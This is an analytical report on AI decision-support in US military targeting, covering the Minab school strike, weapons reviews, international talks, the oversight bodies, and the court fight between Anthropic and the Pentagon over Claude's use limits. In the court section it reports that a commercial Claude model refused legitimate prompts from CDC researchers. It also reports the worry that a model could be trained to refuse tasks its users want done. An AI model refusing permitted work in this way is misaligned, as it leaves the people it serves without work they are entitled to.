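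The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July, urged the department to use the update to tighten its definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Annual reviews would help the rules keep up with the software, but would also give each year's leadership a chance to loosen them.

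The Pentagon maintains that existing law is sufficient. Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions". A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. The department also wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports.

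The Pentagon is right that the law already covers every attack, whatever software the staff used. But Lyngaas notes that it places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain commanders may use AI. If a contract permits any lawful use, disputes about what the law requires, such as whether a commander may rely on a single output, become disputes about what the contract allows. Making the operator responsible does little to protect civilians if the operator lacks the time or evidence to recognise a bad proposal. The department's tenets for responsible AI go further than the law in some respects, but they come from a memo, not a binding instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

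### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds the states that have joined the Protocol. The United States has not joined and reviews its weapons under its own policies.

An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review. Blanchard and Bruun find it much less clear whether a decision-support system does, and write that states and experts have not yet addressed the question systematically. They report the ICRC's argument that software built into a weapon platform is part of a "means" of warfare, and that software that influences how forces use weapons can amount to a "method". Both would then need a review.

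The first half of this argument is easy to accept, because the software that classifies tracks inside a Patriot battery helps determine what the battery shoots at. The second half needs a limit, because weather forecasts and road maps also influence how armies use weapons. A reasonable limit might be to include only software that nominates targets, chooses weapons or predicts civilian deaths, since a commander may rely on its output to answer a legal question. A language model that summarises a target's file would be a borderline case, but its summary could change the decision if it omitted a report of children at the site.

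Lawyers can properly review AI targeting and decision-support software only if they know how it performs. Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that simulations and trials reveal only some of the ways it may fail. The group adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

A review could also check whether the display shows the commander the age of each record, whether she can open the source video, and how many proposals an hour the system sends her. The review couldn't find an outdated address that someone enters into the database two years later, so it doesn't replace checks on each target.

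### International declarations and talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly covers decision-support systems. It is not legally binding, but states that endorse it agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems throughout their lives, and to train staff to understand the systems' limits and reduce automation bias. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

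Human Rights Watch criticises such initiatives for discussing "responsibility" in abstract terms that may obscure states' existing duties. That seems a little harsh on the passage about automation bias, which describes the problem more directly than the Protocol does, although training looks like a weak remedy.

States have discussed a binding agreement in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has met since 2017 and works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Blanchard and Bruun describe wide acceptance that the law allows people to rely on machines to some extent but requires them to retain agency in targeting decisions. Villar reported in April 2026 that states still disagreed about what this requires. Some favour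 "appropriate" human involvement, while others want "meaningful" human control, which critics of "appropriate" consider stricter.

The group's latest working description covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system that only proposes targets doesn't meet this description, even if its users approve every one. An agreement based on it would therefore apply to the drone that hunts tanks but not to Maven or Lavender. The group's mandate called for it to finish in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

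In June 2026, states and other participants met informally in Geneva under UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 to discuss AI in the military domain. Human Rights Watch asked them to discuss red lines and how the duty of precaution applies to AI. Because the meetings were informal, states would need a further process to turn any shared conclusions into binding rules.

National positions differ in how much human involvement they require and what they would ban. Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is close to the American wording. In 2024 its defence ministry added a directive on dependable AI that covers more than weapons. Britain's ASGARD targeting system will test how well these policies work under time pressure. Human Rights Watch reports that, in a 2025 trial in Estonia, ASGARD's backers said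 it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China described the weapons of concern as lethal systems that, among other things, operate without human control throughout a task and that nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon. China could support this ban and still develop most kinds of autonomous weapon, and the ban would not affect software that only advises.

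### The dispute over new rules

The ICRC has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. Its observations on decision-support systems mostly concern how armies should design and use them under existing law. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have rules that guarantee meaningful human control, reliability and traceability. The United States and Russia have opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons and argued that existing humanitarian law is adequate.

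The moratorium would prevent hurried approvals of machine proposals, but its effect would depend on what counts as a "basis". If it also barred planners from using software only to check whether an old military site had become a school, it would remove a useful protection for civilians. States that joined would also worry about enemies that did not.

Opponents of new rules can fairly say that the duty to verify already applies when an officer has three minutes to decide. Their case depends on officers being able to do so with the time and information they get, and the experiments and the accounts from Central Command give reason to doubt that they always can. However, a treaty that left "feasible" or "appropriate" undefined would not help officers much either.

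Blanchard and Bruun argue that states could reasonably add decision-support systems to the existing efforts on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for them, or take no specific approach, and they don't choose between these options. The first would build on years of work on human control, but in the Geneva group it would also bring the consensus rule and a working description that excludes advisory software. A separate process could deal directly with hidden evidence and the speed of review, but states would have to agree to start it. With no specific approach, each army would decide for itself what its commander must see before she approves the strike on the truck.

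## Who checks the systems and the decisions

If each army decides for itself what a commander must see before approving a strike, someone has to check whether commanders see it. In the United States, testers, lawyers, inspectors, members of Congress and judges each do part of this work, though most of them can only recommend changes.

### Testing before use

Congress set up the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 because the armed services were evaluating weapons they wanted to buy. The office approves test plans for major programmes, watches ordinary troops use the equipment in realistic conditions, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon can't enter full production until the office has reported, though the Pentagon can still buy one that got a bad report.

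In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office cut from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. In his memo, he called some of the office's work redundant and said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services still run most tests themselves, but fewer independent evaluators are left to notice when a test is too easy.

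Language models go through a separate check. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new Claude model before it went into operational use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The testers checked the model's security, gave it prompts that imitated real tasks, and compared its answers with those of people and with set baselines. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations. These tests can show that a model summarises a file well, but an error like the one at Minab also depends on whether the file is right and on what the staff do with the summary.

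To test a decision-support system under stress, testers would therefore have to score the staff and the software together, using planted errors like those suggested for field exercises. They would have to count rejected good proposals as well as approved bad ones, since a staff that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They would also need a comparable staff to work through the same cases without the software.

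Such a test needs a lot of cases. To show with 95% confidence that a staff lets through fewer than 5% of wrong proposals, testers would need to plant 59 errors, and the staff would have to catch every one. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, the staff would have to review 5,900 proposals, which would take the illustrative staff of 20 reviewers about six days at 14.4 minutes per target. Planting an error in every fifth proposal would cut this to a few hours, but people who meet errors that often tend to stay alert for them, so the test would overstate how well the staff catches errors when they are rarer.

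The testers would have to repeat the exercise for each kind of strain, and a new model or a redesigned screen could make the old results unreliable. When Pentagon staff replaced Claude, they changed part of what any earlier test had measured.

### Lawyers, commanders and logs

During a campaign, the nearest check is the judge advocate, a military lawyer who works inside the command. Lyngaas reports that Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said his staff had built a system that could strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, expects the need for lawyers to grow at every stage, from buying a weapon to firing it.

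A judge advocate advises the commander, who makes the decision. The lawyer's objection still carries some weight, because a commander who overrules it may later have to explain that to an investigator. In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he didn't want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. A lawyer deciding whether to hold up the opening day of a war would probably have remembered the dismissals, though they don't show that any lawyer at Central Command kept quiet about a target.

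The commander's approval is a check on the staff. It is a much weaker check on haste, since the commander usually sets the pace.

Without a log, it is hard to establish afterwards whether any of these people examined a particular target. The government's version of Claude has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. According to the California ruling, the monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Only the government can audit how its staff use the model, and a risk score wouldn't show whether an officer checked the model's answer.

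Investigators could also use the kind of log that researchers would need to measure AI's effect on a campaign, if it recorded each proposal as it appeared on the screen, including any warnings. They could then determine whether the person who approved a strike had been shown a warning about an outdated record.

Time spent on a file is a rough measure of care, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, and an experienced analyst can reject a bad image in five seconds. Extreme cases are more informative. If one officer approved 300 targets in an hour, at 12 seconds each, the pace alone would show that the review was inadequate.

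Software could also use the log before anyone fires, to alert the commander when the typical review drops below a minute or to hold back new proposals until the staff catch up. Officers may dislike this because the same records could end their careers, and an enemy who stole the log would learn what the army looks for. An inspector outside the chain of command could hold a protected copy, which would also make it harder for anyone to alter the record after a bad strike.

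### Inquiries and inspectors

Military investigators have the best access after a strike, because they can read classified records and question the people involved, but they work for the organisation they are investigating. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the inquiry into the Minab school strike began in March and interviewed service members who had taken part. The article also relays CNN reporting that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike.

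The Army's inquiry into the drone attack at Port Shuaiba shows how the purpose of an investigation limits its findings. A US official told the Associated Press that investigators were trying to establish the facts, not to look for wrongdoing, which would have required a different approach (*Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*). They recommended no disciplinary action. There are good reasons for this kind of inquiry, since witnesses may speak more freely when nobody is trying to punish them. However, the lack of recommended punishments is poor evidence that nobody deserved any.

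The official also said that the post's six medical personnel for 165 soldiers were twice what a rifle company of 140 would typically get. That comparison doesn't show how many a thinly fortified post on an enemy target list needed. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, the survivor who complained to Congress, wants an outside investigation and told the agency that the military "investigating itself just isn't really working".

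The Pentagon's inspector general has more independence and can open an investigation without being asked. But the defence secretary can block inquiries into sensitive operations or intelligence, and targeting involves both. President Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025.

The Government Accountability Office criticised the target database in 2020, before the database became one of the causes of the Minab strike, but the office had no power to make the Pentagon replace it.

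### Congress

Congress can withhold money, change the law and compel testimony, but its members have mostly responded to the Minab strike by writing letters. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that more than two dozen senators, led by the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, asked in July for the findings within a week. They wanted an unclassified version and a plan with specific steps to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing and that it had no updates, and it gave the same answer in October.

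Members of Congress need the report partly because officials have described the basic facts differently. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. However, a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016. In June, President Trump said he had seen nothing to make him believe that the missile was American.

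At a congressional hearing on AI targeting on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The experiments on automation bias support that warning. A hearing records such concerns but doesn't change how fast a headquarters approves targets.

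Two provisions in the defence bill for fiscal 2027 could achieve more. The House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final Minab report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of the report, along with other investigations of civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a final bill in mid-October, The Straits Times reported, so neither provision was yet law.

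A weakness of the House wording is that its 30 days start when the report is complete, and the Pentagon decides when that is. In October, the Pentagon was still calling the nearly finished inquiry ongoing. A fixed date, with an interim report if the work was unfinished, would be harder to evade. Even if a committee received the report, the public and the families in Minab might never read it.

The Republican congressman Thomas Massie went further in November and introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, according to Mehr, an Iranian news agency. He accused Hegseth of systematically dismantling rules meant to limit civilian casualties and said this had led to the strike on the school. Trump defended Hegseth. Removing him would take a majority in the House and two-thirds of the Senate.

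### Courts and outside investigators

American judges seldom examine individual strikes. In 2017, the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by relatives of two Yemenis killed in a 2012 US drone strike, ruling that the Constitution leaves such decisions to the elected branches. A family from Minab would probably face the same obstacle. Military courts can try service members, but only if commanders or military prosecutors bring charges.

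Outside investigators can't force anyone to answer questions. They work from satellite images, video, weapon fragments and interviews, which are often enough to establish what a missile hit and who died. The UN mission reached its finding on Minab this way. This evidence doesn't show what was on a targeting officer's screen, so outsiders can say much more about the result of a strike than about the part AI played in it.

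Journalists have done better on that question because officials talk to them. Reuters reported on 5 March, five days after the strike, that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. When Gillibrand, a member of the committee that oversees the armed forces, demanded the Minab report in October, she cited Bloomberg reporting that relied on anonymous officials. This arrangement is fragile because it depends on people who risk their jobs by speaking.

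### What Anthropic refused

Companies that supply the software can also try to limit its use. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given what a mistake could do, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

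At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

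### What the Pentagon objected to

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained the second claim by saying that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits.

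If that account is right, this is a serious objection. A company employee on the phone would know far less about the operation than the officers, and people could die while the officers waited for an answer. But Anthropic was offering exceptions to limits it could have left absolute, and the judge found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operations.

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that link this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the label was imposed, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Whatever the executive meant, the question understandably alarmed a department planning further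 operations.

The government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Undisputed evidence had shown that the company can't access a model once the government has deployed it. A narrower worry remained that Anthropic could train the next version to refuse tasks the Pentagon wanted done.

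### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had used two laws to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in a preliminary decision on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

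| | California | Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in November | Permanent injunction against the Pentagon | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

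The two rulings differ largely because they apply different laws. Lin held that the first law covers hostile sabotage and that nothing suggested Anthropic would sabotage its model. The Washington majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, and that it was enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version, because the Pentagon can't keep using old models indefinitely. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the judges also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency.

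Lin gave little weight to what appears to be the same incident. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model. It refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that training can stop a model from doing legitimate government work, but it is weaker evidence about the version built for national security users. Apart from the dispute over terms, Anthropic had received only positive feedback on that version.

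The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and the fact that they were applying different statutes doesn't explain that disagreement. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, while the Washington majority found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin was also judging Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Those measures look much more like punishment than a decision to stop buying a product does.

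In her dissent in Washington, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument when it sought a rehearing on 13 October, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

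*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) calls a rehearing likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, since the full court turns down most rehearing requests.

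Even a complete victory in the case would not put Claude back into Maven, because Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier. The case will mainly affect whether other companies dare to refuse a term the Pentagon insists on.

### Suppliers as a check on a military

The case for letting suppliers set limits is that they know their models' weaknesses better than most customers do. A company that has seen its model fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from another supplier. If the limits are fixed and both sides know them before signing, a commander can also plan around them.

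The case against letting a supplier limit military uses is that nobody elected the supplier. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves the military uncertain about what its tools will do. This argument is convincing for limits that a company interprets case by case during a war, but less convincing for a ban on two named uses, because an officer can know in advance what the ban covers, at least outside borderline cases.

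Uncertainty about the models is a separate problem. During oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who was in the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that this was no more true of Claude than of other such models. This opacity is a reason to test every model thoroughly, including those that replaced Claude.

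Anthropic had little practical power to enforce its limits, which existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see what Pentagon users asked Claude to do, so if an officer had broken the terms, it would probably have learned of it from press reports. Its only power was to refuse to sell, and the Pentagon found other suppliers within months.

The limits would not have covered the strike on Minab either, because a person approved it. Villar argues that a ban on fully autonomous weapons wrongly suggests that a person's approval is the main safeguard. A supplier worried about errors like the one at Minab would need different terms, such as requirements to keep logs or to retest the whole system after each major update.

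Palantir is better placed than a model supplier to ask for such terms, because it builds the screens that targeting staff use. But it markets Maven for its speed, so it has little commercial reason to tell its customer to slow down, and Anthropic's experience gives Palantir a reason to keep quiet.
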